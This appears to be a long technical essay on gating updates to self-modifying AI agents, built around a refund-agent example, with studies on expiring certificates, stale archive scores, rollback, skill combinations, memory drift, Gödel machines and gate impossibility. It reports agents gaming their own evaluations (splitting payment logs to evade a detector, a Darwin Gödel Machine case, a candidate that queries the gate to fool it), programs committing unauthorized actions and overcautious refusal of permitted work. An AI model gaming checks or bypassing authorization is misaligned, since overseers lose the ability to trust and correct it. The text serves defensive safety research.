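The law behind these plans prevents one form of chained comparison. Many devices reach the market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, only the version from before the planned changes may serve as a predicate, so a manufacturer can't let a device get slightly worse under its plan and then use the weaker version as the standard for the next one. However, the section doesn't limit the total error over repeated tests.

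Test tasks still need to be representative when the limit is fixed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier procedures against bio-creep control the error rate only if all the data over the entire period come independently from one distribution. A run of 30 updates may take months, long enough for the shop's mix of customers to change.

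## Why a version that passed can later violate the constraint

Testing every candidate against the same limit stops small losses from adding up, but each test covers only the conditions it was run under. Premise 5, that a certificate stays true after adoption, holds only if the version, the tasks, the environment and the rule all stay the same. Any of them can change without an update.

| Held fixed | Change after adoption | Effect on a refund agent with a 0.2% violation rate |
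|---|---|---|
| Version | The agent stores a new note, or its provider replaces the model under the same name | Unknown until someone tests again |
| Tasks | In the holiday season, the share of tasks in which a violation is possible rises from 10% to 30% | The rate rises to 0.6% |
| Environment | The payment service starts to let managers withdraw approvals | Every stored approval that a manager has withdrawn can lead to a violation |
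| Rule | The shop lowers the cap from $200 to $100, and 3% of tasks contain an unapproved payment between the two | The rate rises to 3.2% |

In the holiday season, the agent behaves exactly as it did before. It still breaks the constraint in 2% of the tasks where a violation is possible, but there are three times as many of those tasks.

### Gradual change

High-confidence policy improvement assumes that the environment stays the same. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) replaces this with a weaker assumption. The goal is a new policy that, with probability at least 1 − α, does at least as well as a known safe policy in a chosen future episode (one complete task).

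Limiting how fast the environment changes isn't enough. Suppose that from one episode to the next, the probabilities of the next state change by at most ε_P in total and the expected rewards by at most ε_R. The expected return of a fixed policy can then change per episode by up to

L = γ · R_max · ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, ε_P = 0.001 and ε_R = 0, L is 9.9. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so they can change by at most 200. After 21 episodes the bound is 207.9, which no longer rules out any possible change.

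Chandak and colleagues assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve over time. Their algorithm, SPIN, uses importance weighting to estimate how a candidate would have performed in each past episode, then fits a curve to these estimates and extends it to forecast future performance. The candidate replaces the safe policy only if the lower confidence bound on its forecast is above the upper bound on the safe policy's forecast.

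SPIN was tested on a simulated recommender system whose user's interests changed with the seasons. An error meant choosing a policy worse than the safe one, and the target was an error rate of at most 5%. A test that ignored the changes had an error rate of 19.8% when interests changed slowly and 11.9% when they changed fastest. SPIN, which accounted for them, had error rates of 4.7% and 6.6%. The test that ignored the changes made fewer errors when interests changed fast because its estimates were noisier, so it approved fewer updates.

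SPIN could help with a seasonal shift in the refund agent's tasks, as long as the old records cover any new tool the edit adds. It also assumes that the agent's own actions don't cause the shift. That assumption would fail if customers heard that the agent settles claims quickly and sent more of them. SPIN doesn't cover sudden changes either, such as a new kind of permission.

### A new kind of permission

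Zhang and colleagues studied such a jump. In their authorization experiments, a language model repeatedly edits a small program that handles a stream of requests, while permissions change between requests. There are four families of tasks:

| Task family | The program may act only if | What can make an earlier check outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Session authorization | The session is active and has current permission for the resource | Someone revokes the session or the permission |
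| Filesystem containment | The file's real location is inside the permitted folder | A symbolic link (a pointer to another file) changes its target |
| Tool approval | An unexpired token covers the tool, resource and amount, and has uses left | Someone cancels the token or ties it to something else |
| User consent | The simulated user has agreed to this action and the agreement still applies | The user withdraws consent, or the action changes |

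Checking permission uses 10 to 12 units of service, while the protected action uses one. A program can therefore avoid most of its service use by storing the result of a check and reusing it. The editors were Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash, Qwen3 Coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in different combinations across the experiments. They were instructed to reduce service use or make the code clearer, and always to preserve the authorization rules.

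To test whether certificates expire, the researchers had Qwen, Sonnet and GPT produce 24 histories each, all starting from a correct program. For four rounds, the gate applied every test it had. The researchers then changed the service so that, in half of the histories, a permission could depend on another permission further up a chain, and withdrawing the upper one cancelled the lower one. In the other half, a permission could depend on how the service classified the resource. Neither change altered the permission's own version number, which a program could look up for one unit instead of the 12 needed for a full check.

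After the change, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT had optimised performed unauthorized actions. Sonnet's programs tended to refuse permitted work instead, and Qwen's stayed correct. The starting version stayed correct in all 72 histories because it checks the current permission with the service on every request.

The refund agent would face the same problem if a senior manager could withdraw a junior manager's authority to approve refunds. The stored approval would not change, so an agent that checked only the stored copy would still pay the refund.

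### Old scores in an archive

Once the new tests were in place, ordinary editing replaced the unsafe programs in the next round. However, some self-improving systems keep an archive of earlier programs and choose among them by their recorded scores. When such a system used scores from before the change, it kept all 22 unsafe programs running for the remaining six rounds. In 123 of these 132 cases (22 programs over six rounds), a new program that passed the current tests was available.

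Rechecking only the program that the editor revises didn't help, because the unsafe program kept running. Rechecking the program that runs removed all 22 failures on the main tests and required 23% more test runs.

Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with components of two existing search systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. GPT and Sonnet edited programs in 48 histories, and the permissions changed after the eighth edit. In 22 of these histories, all with GPT, an unsafe program stayed in use until the hundredth edit because of old scores, although the archive contained a correct one. In one case, the program from the third edit stayed in use because of an old score of 0.108, although it scored zero on the current tests. The archive already contained correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits.

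In another branch of the same histories, the researchers refreshed all the scores after the twentieth edit and continued the search. They also tried leaving the search unchanged and using current tests only to choose which program to run. The table gives the results for 48 histories. A program counts as unsafe if it causes any unauthorized effect in the tests, and as fully correct only if it causes none and completes all permitted work.

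| Selection | Unsafe, main tests | Fully correct, main tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores, 60 edits | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed scores, 60 edits | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |
| Old scores, 100 edits | 22 | 10 | 24 | 9 |
| Current tests for the choice only, 100 edits | 0 | 48 | 6 | 42 |

The independent tests, which played no part in editing or selection, used longer chains of permissions and mixed requests that involved several tokens. One program that failed these tests stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all requests. After a permission changed, a check for request A updated that number, so the program then treated its old decision for request B as current.

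Refreshing the scores replaces outdated results but doesn't fill gaps in the tests. After the change, the main suite had 36 streams of requests. Even if these were a random sample of normal work, a perfect result would rule out only failure rates above about 8% at 95% confidence.

### When the gate rejects every candidate

Keeping the incumbent after a rejection makes sense if the incumbent is safe, but sometimes it fails the test too. If the gate then rejects every candidate, a version known to be unsafe keeps running.

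In the authorization experiments, programs that had passed could later fail even when the rules stayed the same. In some experiments, the gate used only half of its test categories for the first three rounds and all of them from the fourth. Unsafe programs passed in the early rounds, and the full tests later exposed them.

To isolate the effect of the rule, Zhang and colleagues took 42 failed programs and had GPT and Sonnet propose two repairs for each. All of GPT's proposals failed for six of the programs, and all of Sonnet's failed for eight. In all 14 cases, keeping the incumbent left an unsafe program running, while returning to the starting version restored safety.

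A follow-up with 198 histories shows that such failures can persist. After the full tests began, 346 rounds ended with an unsafe program in use. In each of them, the gate had rejected the incumbent and both candidates but left the incumbent running. Qwen was the editor in all but one of these rounds. GPT's programs stayed correct throughout, so a better editor makes such rounds much rarer, but the gate still needs a rule for when it rejects all three programs.

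### Recheck, roll back or pause

After a relevant change, the gate should test the incumbent again. If the incumbent fails, there are several options:

| Rule | Evidence from the authorization experiments | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the incumbent | Unsafe in all 14 cases described above | A known failure continues |
| Return to the latest version that passed the old tests | After the permission change, 20 of 72 such versions were unsafe and 15 failed in other ways | The old certificate may have expired too |
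| Return to the starting version | Correct in all 72 histories after the permission change | A new rule can invalidate it, and all improvements are lost |
| Return to an earlier version that passes now | Correct at the end of all 288 histories in the main study | There may be no such version |
| Pause | No unauthorized actions while the agent is idle | No service |

In 24 histories of a separate experiment, a new requirement for receipts made every earlier program invalid, including the starting version. The editor found a repair after one round in 23 of these histories and after two rounds in the other. In that one, an unsafe program ran for a round under the rule of keeping the incumbent, while no program ran under the pause rule.

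It is therefore sensible to recheck the incumbent first, look for an earlier version that passes now if the incumbent fails, and pause if there is none. In the main study, this kind of rollback cut service costs by 43.5% compared with the starting version. Keeping the incumbent after rejection saved 60.9%, but only 193 of the 288 final programs were fully correct. These savings exclude the cost of testing, which was greater than the savings when each version handled only one batch of work. With 100 batches per version, the total cost including tests was about 65% of the starting version's.

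It also matters which version of the code is edited. After six rounds under the rule of keeping the incumbent, the original three editors had left 14 of the 42 failed programs unsafe, compared with only one when they revised the starting version instead. GPT and Sonnet repaired nearly all of the programs either way.

These experiments used fixed test suites without an error budget. For the refund agent, each recheck is another chance to pass an unsafe version. If the shop searches an archive of ten versions and allows a 5% total chance of passing an unsafe one, each version needs 1,058 tasks without a violation instead of 598. Trying the starting version first is better because it needs only one test and had the most careful initial checks.

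The shop also needs to know when to recheck, because some changes are announced but a shift in customers' claims isn't. It can use its payment records as an alarm, with the same betting method as the gate but with the null hypothesis that the violation rate is at most 0.5%. Each violation multiplies the wealth by 4, and each task without one multiplies it by about 0.985. If the true rate jumps to 2%, the wealth goes from 1 to 20 after about 290 tasks on average, with about six unapproved payments. A long safe period would push the wealth close to zero and delay the alarm, so the shop has to reset the wealth to 1 regularly, each time with up to a 5% chance of a false alarm.

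Rollback must also deal with what the rejected version stored, such as the refund agent's file of approvals. Chen and colleagues point out that a recovery has to cover every place where the stored material could take effect again, even though one successful path is enough to prove an attack.

### Edits that are safe alone and unsafe together

The shop might remove only the edit that seems to have caused the problem, instead of restoring a whole earlier version. But this can create a version that nobody has tested. If the agent adopted edits A, B and C in that order, the gate tested A alone, then A with B, then all three. It never tested A with C, which is what remains after B is removed.

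Suppose edit A adds a summary of past dealings to each customer's record, including any refunds a manager approved. Edit B lets the agent skip asking a manager if the record already contains an approval. With A alone, the agent still asks a manager about every large payment. With B alone, the record contains an approval only if a manager has just approved the current payment. With both edits, the agent can make a payment for a lamp because a manager once approved one for a television. If 1% of tasks are large claims from customers with an earlier approval, the violation rate rises from 0.2% to 1.2%.

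With v₀ for the incumbent's rate and Δ for each edit's separate effect, the combined rate is

v(A, B) = v₀ + Δ_A + Δ_B + I(A, B).

Here both separate effects are zero and the interaction I is one percentage point. Testing A and B separately can't reveal I, however many tasks the tests use.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general version of this. If reaching a forbidden result requires two capabilities at once, an agent with only one of them is safe, but an agent with both is not. When all such rules are known, a program can quickly compute everything a given set of capabilities makes possible. The refund agent's problem is harder because there is no complete list of the ways a model may interpret a sentence in a record.

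Twenty edits form 190 pairs. At 3,400 tasks per pair, testing them all takes 646,000 tasks and still misses violations that need three edits at once. Testing the 1,140 groups of three would take another 3.9 million tasks. A single test of the complete version takes 3,400 tasks and includes every interaction that occurs in normal work. This is much better, although the shop has to repeat the test whenever the combination of edits changes. Pairwise tests are mainly useful for finding the cause of a failure.

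The harness may also load only some of the stored skills for each task. If it loads two of 20 skills and all pairs are equally common, a test with 3,400 tasks includes each pair about 18 times. The test still bounds the overall violation rate, but only while customers' requests lead the harness to load the pairs in the same proportions as in the test.

#### Experiments with combined skills

In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) paired a skill that finds a target, such as a file or a device, with one that can act on it. Across nine models and 150 cases, agents with only the acting skill caused harm in 1.4% of trials, and those with only the finding skill never did. Agents with both skills and a neutrally worded task caused harm in 33.6% of trials on average, with rates ranging from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. The low rates for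 single skills are partly due to the scoring, which counted a trial as harmful only if the agent found a target and then acted on it.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to the refund agent, ten models decided on risky requests after reading different kinds of context. On average, the models approved 15.7% of requests after reading unrelated context and 34.0% after reading advice that sounded favourable but wasn't a formal approval. GPT-5.4's rate fell slightly, from 9.5% to 7.3%, while Kimi-K2's rose from 47.3% to 88.4%.

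Checking the capabilities of each pair of skills takes much less computation than running the agent to test them. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, scanned 1,520 public skills for capabilities such as reading files or sending data over a network. On their own, 651 of the skills had no forbidden combination, which left 211,575 pairs to check. The scan flagged 22.25% of these pairs. Human review of a sample of 200 flagged combinations suggests that only about 18% of all flagged combinations were real risks. Testing every pair on 3,400 tasks each would have taken about 719 million task runs, so a crude scan may be the only practical way to cover a large library.

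A dangerous pair of skills doesn't necessarily make an agent more willing to cause harm. When Wang and colleagues explicitly asked six models to download and run a program, the models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, in 11 with a flagged pair and in 12 with an unrelated pair. In this experiment, the request and the model mattered more than the pair.

### Memory changes between tests

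Memory is the hardest case because the agent can change it after every task. Each new note can interact with earlier notes and with every other part of the harness, and it usually takes effect without passing through a gate.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens as ordinary, harmless tasks fill an agent's memory. When an email agent processed 1,867 messages from the energy company Enron, violations accumulated both with and without memory, because the messages became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Counting violations over time would therefore not have shown whether memory contributed to them.

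One study built an agent's memory from the first part of a series of tasks, froze it, and ran a fixed set of test requests that couldn't change it. The study repeated this with longer and longer parts of the series, and ran the same requests without memory for comparison. A violation counted as caused by memory only if the agent behaved safely without memory and the unsafe content could have come from the retrieved notes. These violations tended to become more common as the memory grew, both in office assistants with different memory designs and in agents with access to files and credentials. Changing the order of the tasks made little difference, so the accumulated content seems to have been the main cause.

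The method is well suited to detecting a trend, but not to certifying a limit of 0.5%. For the office assistants, the automatic judge agreed with human reviewers in only about 91% of cases. Some of the test requests had also already led to violations in a pilot run.

#### A frozen memory and the procedure that writes it

Let v(m) be the agent's violation rate with memory m. A test with a frozen memory can show that v(m) ≤ d for that one memory. As the agent continues to work, it produces memories M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, which depend on the customers it happens to meet and on its own earlier actions. Certifying the procedure that writes the memory means showing that, with high probability,

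v(M_n) ≤ d for every n up to some N.

An agent that starts with a good memory can still violate the constraint after later memory updates. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to 19 puzzles that it had already solved without memory. When it summarised all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19 puzzles. When it used the same solutions but updated its memory after each puzzle, it solved only ten by the tenth pass.

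The fall is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had solved before. In a broader test with 33 puzzles and ten runs, the average success rate fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten passes. Newer models also declined when they managed their own memory. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48% by step 400. These are task scores, not violation rates, but they show that an agent tested at its peak can perform worse later.

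To certify the writing procedure, the shop needs many independent histories, because all the tasks within one history share the same memory. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of histories ever produce a memory above the limit, it needs at least 59 histories without such a memory, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. If each history has 10,000 tasks and the shop tests ten frozen copies of the memory on 3,400 tasks each, it runs 44,000 tasks per history and about 2.6 million in total. This count ignores errors in the individual tests and anything that happens between the copies.

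The simulated customers would have to return, react to earlier answers and give ratings, as real ones do. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests keeping the history and the task the same while changing one thing, such as a fact or a permission, and tracing the effect. This test could show whether the refund agent stops using an approval after a manager withdraws it, but it wouldn't measure how often the agent violates the constraint in normal work.

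Guaranteeing only the average violation rate across histories takes less testing. The shop could run 598 independent histories, stop each at a random point and check the next task. If none of the 598 tasks contains a violation, the average rate is below 0.5% at 95% confidence. But one history in 250 could still end up with a memory that causes a violation in every task.

Freezing the memory between tests is more practical for most shops. The agent can still propose notes, but the harness holds them back until the gate has tested them as a batch. If the agent writes one note for every ten tasks, 10,000 tasks produce 1,000 notes. Testing each note separately would take 3.4 million tasks, while testing them together takes 3,400. But the agent learns nothing from its latest customers until the next test, and one bad note can delay all the others.

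## Keeping the test outside what the agent can edit

Freezing the memory between tests works only if the agent can't unfreeze it. Premise 6, that the agent cannot edit the gate, is rarely in doubt in ordinary reinforcement learning, because training changes the parameters of a policy while the algorithm, the cost function and the recorded trajectories stay outside the policy. An agent that edits code may be able to reach all of these, because the gate, the test tasks, the logs and the definition of a violation are also files.

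A harmful edit of this kind can look like routine cleanup. Suppose the refund agent changes its logs so that a $270 refund for three items produces three $90 records instead of one. A detector that looks for payments above $200 now misses the refund. The measured violation rate falls, but the agent still pays $270 without approval. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of coding agents that rewrite their own code, documents a case in which such an agent defeated its own evaluation.

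### The Gödel machine

One could let the agent edit everything, including the gate, but demand a proof first. This is the idea of Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. The machine starts with a program for acting in the world and a program that searches for proofs, and it may rewrite both. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment and a utility function u. Typically, u is the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life. Before each rewrite, the machine has to prove that

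u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present program).

The right-hand side covers everything the present program might still do, including finding a better rewrite later. A proof therefore shows that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber calls such changes globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent.

A Gödel machine may replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. Suppose the refund agent were a Gödel machine whose utility function included a large penalty for every unapproved payment. To raise its limit from 0.5% to 5%, it would have to prove that the benefits of the change outweighed the extra penalties under its current utility function.

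But the proof is about the utility function as written. Schmidhuber defines utility through the reward signals the machine receives, and notes that in some environments the best course is to trigger the same reward forever and delete the proof searcher. If the refund agent's penalty depended on recorded violations, a rewrite that stopped the recording could be provably useful. So even a Gödel machine would need a definition of a violation that it can't influence.

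### Why such proofs are out of reach

Some changes would be easy to prove worthwhile, such as Schmidhuber's example of doubling the speed of a subroutine, which takes only a moment to install. The axioms can include probability theory, so uncertainty alone doesn't prevent a proof. Wu and colleagues point out that the hard part is obtaining a formal model of a complex learning system and then proving something about it.

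The weights of a language model in principle describe it completely, but nobody knows how to derive from them whether an agent built on it will take "settle their claims at once" as permission to skip a manager's approval. Checking every case is impossible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. For a proof, the axioms would also have to describe the customers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a new testing tool that seems likely to help a coding agent but, if optimised for one setup, may confuse the agent in others. They consider such proofs impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine evaluates its changes on coding benchmarks instead.

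A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Under this rule, the refund agent would probably never change its prompts.

Proofs are more realistic for narrow properties of ordinary code. The shop could plausibly prove that its payment program never sends more than $200 without a matching approval, whatever the model outputs. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues work in this direction in *SEVerA*. They object that existing self-evolving agents have no formal guarantees of safety or correctness, and they treat writing an agent's code as a problem with constraints.

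### A candidate that depends on the verdict

Perhaps an automatic gate could judge every candidate correctly without a proof from the agent. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no gate can do this in general. Their theorem concerns a gate, a score and a set of candidates with these properties:

1. The gate is a program that always stops and answers yes or no.
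2. The true score depends only on what a version does, not on how its code is written, and some possible version scores higher than another.
3. A candidate can be any program, including one that runs the gate.
4. The gate is right about every pair of incumbent and candidate. It adopts only improvements (soundness) and adopts every improvement (completeness).

These can't all be true. Take an incumbent p with a score of 0 and a candidate q that first runs the gate to find out whether it would let q replace p. If it would, q behaves badly and scores 0; otherwise, q behaves well and scores 1. A gate that adopts q isn't sound, because q is then no better than p. A gate that rejects q isn't complete, because it has turned down an improvement.

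For this to work, q has to contain a description of itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computable functions, guarantees that such programs exist. The first property ensures that q gets an answer from the gate, and the second ensures that the two behaviors lead to different scores.

The same argument applies to a constraint if we replace "is an improvement" with "has a violation rate below 0.5%" and define q to ask managers for approval only if the gate would reject q.

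Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide a non-trivial property of what other programs compute. They extend the result to several variants. A procedure that only has to find one improvement in a list also fails, because the list can consist of a candidate like q and copies of the incumbent. A randomized gate can't give the right answer with probability at least two thirds in every case, because another program could then simulate all its coin flips, pick the more likely answer and be right every time, which the theorem rules out.

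Hiding the gate's code makes q hard to write, but q still exists, and the proposer learns a little more about the gate from each verdict. A gate that changes its state between tests still has a failing candidate in every state. The theorem applies only to fully automated gates, so it doesn't cover human reviewers.

### Restrictions that remove the impossibility

The result no longer applies if the score counts only what a candidate achieves within T steps, the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, and the proposer has limited time to produce each one. The gate can then run every candidate for T steps and compare the scores. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure selects only improvements and finds one whenever the proposals include one.

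The candidate q fails here because it runs out of time. The gate simulates each candidate for up to T steps, so running the gate takes more than T steps. A candidate that has to run the gate first can't finish within T steps, so it scores 0.

Exact scores for an agent that talks to customers also require a finite number of possible actions and replies, with known probabilities. Even with ten possible replies at each of 20 steps, the gate would have to evaluate up to 10²⁰ conversations. The shop also doesn't know the probabilities, so it has to sample tasks and gets a statistical guarantee instead of an exact one.

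Another solution is to generate candidates without any information about the gate. This prevents the construction of q, but it also prevents the agent from learning from rejections.

Time limits also create a problem, because the gate's verdicts are correct only for the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this score rises while the true score falls. In an example with 20 tasks, the starting version solves all of them, but too slowly for any to count. Each update makes the agent solve one task quickly and fail another completely. After ten updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 10, while the true score has fallen from 20 to 10. No candidate examines the gate or tries to deceive it. Similarly, a three-day test of the refund agent can miss a wrongly reused approval if customers usually return after a week. The paper recommends occasionally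 repeating the evaluation with a larger time budget, which would reveal the loss.

### What an overcautious gate gives up

The theorem shows that no gate can be both sound and complete. Soundness alone is easy, since a gate that rejects everything is sound. A gate that accepts only proved improvements is also sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it rejects infinitely many real improvements.

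This matters little for the shop, which mainly wants to keep unsafe versions out. Its gate is already incomplete, since the shortest test rejects 70% of candidates that are as safe as the starting version. The exception is when the current version is unsafe, because the shop then needs the option to roll back or pause.

A simpler candidate than q is a bigger threat to a cautious gate. Suppose an edit tells the refund agent to wait one minute for a manager and then pay. Simulated managers always answer in time, but real ones may take an hour. The candidate therefore passes at any threshold. It doesn't need to predict the gate's verdict or contain a hidden rule about tests. A gate that the agent cannot edit can still certify this version.

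### Capacity and a growing set of tools

Test data can also become inadequate as an agent changes, even if the agent never touches the gate. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider the set of all versions an agent could reach under its own rule for adopting edits. They measure the set's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases on which the versions can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. They prove that an agent is guaranteed to learn from a limited sample, whatever the distribution of tasks, if and only if this capacity has an upper bound.

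Their example is a learner that classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial and may raise the degree by one whenever that increases its utility. A polynomial of degree 999 can match any yes-or-no labels on 1,000 points, even random ones. Once the learner reaches that degree, a perfect score on those points is no evidence that it will classify a new point correctly, even though each increase in degree looked like progress.

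The theorem concerns the capacity of all reachable versions together, so limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough. With a fixed harness, the refund agent is a single policy and has a capacity of zero, but new tools and notes can keep enlarging the set of reachable versions. For instance, an agent that can store one decision per case can fit as many cases as its memory has entries.

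A size limit on the harness is one way to get a bound. If the harness has at most 10,000 characters, or 80,000 bits, there are fewer than 2⁸⁰⁰⁰¹ possible versions. Suppose the shop tests all of them on the same tasks and adopts only versions without a violation. To be 95% sure that no version at or above the 0.5% limit can pass, it needs

n = ln(2⁸⁰⁰⁰¹ / 0.05) / (−ln 0.995),

or about 11 million tasks. Twice as large a harness needs about twice as many. With no size limit, no number of tasks is enough, because some version could store the right behaviour for every task in the test.

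Testing each frozen candidate on fresh tasks avoids this problem, because the test then has to be valid only for that version. Under the error budget described earlier, each of the first 30 tests needs at most about 2,000 violation-free tasks, however many tools the agent has. Adding tools therefore doesn't invalidate the gate, but it makes reused test tasks much less trustworthy. It also makes the agent's own search less reliable, because more edits will fit its limited records by chance.

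Wang and colleagues propose Two-Gate, a rule for safely reusing test data. A candidate must belong to a family of versions with a capacity limit fixed in advance, and its measured error must be at least 2ε + τ below the current version's. Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error across the family, and τ is a chosen margin. With high probability, every adoption then lowers the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 20%, can't fall below 5%, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can adopt at most 15 updates. The chance that the guarantee fails doesn't grow with the number of tests, but a large family makes ε so large that few candidates pass.

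The capacity of a real agent is difficult to quantify. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that computable estimates may be very loose and may stop being valid when several parts change together. *Scientific CI/CD for Self-Modifying Discovery Agents* proposes that, in AI systems that do research, the gate score each edit for the tools, memory, data access and autonomy it adds. The scores would at least make growth visible, but they would need a proven link to capacity before the theorem applied.

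The theorem is also about the worst case. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often work well on new data even though their capacity far exceeds what such theorems allow. An agent that keeps adding tools loses this guarantee, but it may still learn well.

### A fixed layer around the gate

Two-Gate itself depends on premise 6. Its guarantee holds only if the rule stays fixed, or if every change to the rule preserves the capacity limit. A second gate could check changes to the first, but the second gate would then need protection too, and Wang and colleagues leave this regress unsolved. In the later paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) warn that an agent may become less responsive to correction while its visible behaviour stays acceptable. Changes to the part that decides which edits to accept can cause this.

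In practice, the way to stop the regress is to put the gate where the agent can't edit it. In SGM, the method of Wu and colleagues, a protected layer holds the evaluator, the access to test data, the code that issues certificates and the record of the error budget. Candidates can't rewrite or bypass this layer. If people change the limit or the detector, they need to justify the change separately, because certificates issued under the old rule don't justify it. The Gödel machine takes the opposite approach, and Schmidhuber's optimality theorem relies on all of the machine's software being modifiable.

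For the refund agent, protecting the gate's own file wouldn't be enough:

| What needs protection | Edit that would corrupt it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Payment records | The agent logs each item separately | The payment service writes the records |
| Approvals | The workflow marks a payment as approved | Only the managers' system can issue approvals |
| Test tasks | A memory note stores the right answers | The gate draws new tasks after freezing the candidate |
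| Shared code | The agent changes a function for adding up amounts that the detector also uses | The gate runs its own copy |
| Error budget | A restart sets the number of past tests back to zero | The count is stored where the agent can't write |

If the evaluator is a language model, the candidate can influence it even when its code and instructions are protected, because the candidate writes part of the text that the evaluator reads. The evaluator might accept the sentence "A manager has approved this" in a conversation even if no manager has. A detector that reads only the payment service's records doesn't have this weakness.

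In *HarnessX* (2026), the software-repair harness installs the official tests before it applies the model's changes, and it blocks any attempt to write to the test files. On 55 tasks, the failures were mostly incomplete repairs (62%), and the paper credits these two measures with preventing the agent from gaming the evaluation. The Darwin Gödel Machine also prevents its agents from changing how the system maintains its archive or selects the next agent to modify, although Zhang and colleagues leave lifting this restriction to future work.

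Unlike the other premises, premise 6 is largely under the shop's control, because the shop can enforce most of it with ordinary access rights. But this also prevents the agent from improving the gate, so a flaw in the detector, such as ignoring the total, will remain through every update until a person fixes it.

### SEA

The most elaborate design of this kind is SEA, which Sengupta developed at JPMorgan Chase and published in July 2026. It has four layers:

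1. A language model with frozen weights.
2. A small "steering adapter", which sets the probabilities of a few short strategy instructions, such as "localize and edit early". The agent draws one of them and adds it to its prompt.
3. The harness, with prompts, tools, memory and step limits. The system gives every state of the harness its own version.
4. A controller outside the agent, which holds the gates, the error budget and a record of every decision.

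The agent can modify only the two middle layers. The main gate for harness edits covers only changes to the number of steps the agent may spend reading before it has to edit something, the total number of steps, and the strategy guidance. The gate runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and computes a lower confidence bound on the gain in reward. It then subtracts an allowance in case the edit changes the conditions under which the agent is judged, and adopts the candidate if the result is above a small negative tolerance. Because the tolerance is negative, the slow decline described earlier remains possible.

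SEA also separates the tests that guide the agent from the tests that grade it. For each software problem, a model writes tests from the description. The system keeps a test only if it fails on the unrepaired code, since a test that already passes doesn't detect the problem. The agent can run these tests any number of times, while the official tests run once, on the finished repair.

Sengupta evaluated SEA on 52 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that people have checked for solvability:

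| Model | Solved without SEA's algorithms | Solved with them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 18 | 22 |
| Qwen 3.6 (27B) | 24 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 34 |
| GLM 5.2 | 24 | 28 |

Part of the gain could come from the surrounding software rather than the algorithms. In a control run with that software in place and every algorithm switched off, GPT-5.5 solved 29 problems, five fewer than with the algorithms on. The figure for GLM 5.2 without the algorithms already comes from this kind of control.

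However, each number comes from a single run, and runs can vary widely. GPT-5.5 solved 36 problems, the best result of all, with only the gate for harness edits switched on. But the gate accepted no edits, so the agent worked in the same configuration as the control. These two runs of effectively the same agent differed by seven problems, more than the gain of five. All five models did better with the algorithms, so a real benefit is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

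The results provide even less evidence about gated harness edits. Sengupta switched this gate off in the runs with the full system because one round of it took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for the other scheduled algorithms together. Other mechanisms could still change the harness, for instance by adding frequently used sequences of steps to a library. But no experiment showed the main gate adopting an edit, so the results can't show how well it separates good edits from bad ones.

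SEA also has no proven guarantee for its algorithms in combination, and Sengupta describes the safety of the combination as an open conjecture. The algorithms draw on published theorems, most of which assume that the data and the evaluator don't depend on the agent. In SEA, the agent produces much of its own data, and each accepted change affects what the other algorithms observe. The allowance for changed conditions depends on a constant that the user has to choose, because no method of estimating it during a run comes with a guarantee. The reward in these experiments measures progress on software problems, so even a complete proof would not bound the refund agent's violation rate unless the gate also tested the constraint.

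## Checking every action instead of every update

The gates described so far are meant to show that a new version won't break the constraint. A developer can instead let the agent change freely and control its actions with a runtime check, a fixed program outside the agent that allows or blocks each action before it takes effect.

Let h be the sequence of outside effects so far, such as payments and approvals. The check allows an action only if h followed by that action contains no violation. The sequence starts empty, so it contains no violation at first, and no allowed action adds one, so a violation never occurs. This argument doesn't depend on the policy π, so J_C(π) is 0 for every version of the agent, whatever it has written into its memory, tools or workflow. The shop therefore needs no test tasks or error budget. The result also covers candidates under test and a memory that changes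 after every task.

The argument needs four conditions:

- No action bypasses the check.
- The check has enough information to apply the rule.
- That information is current.
- A safe alternative always exists.

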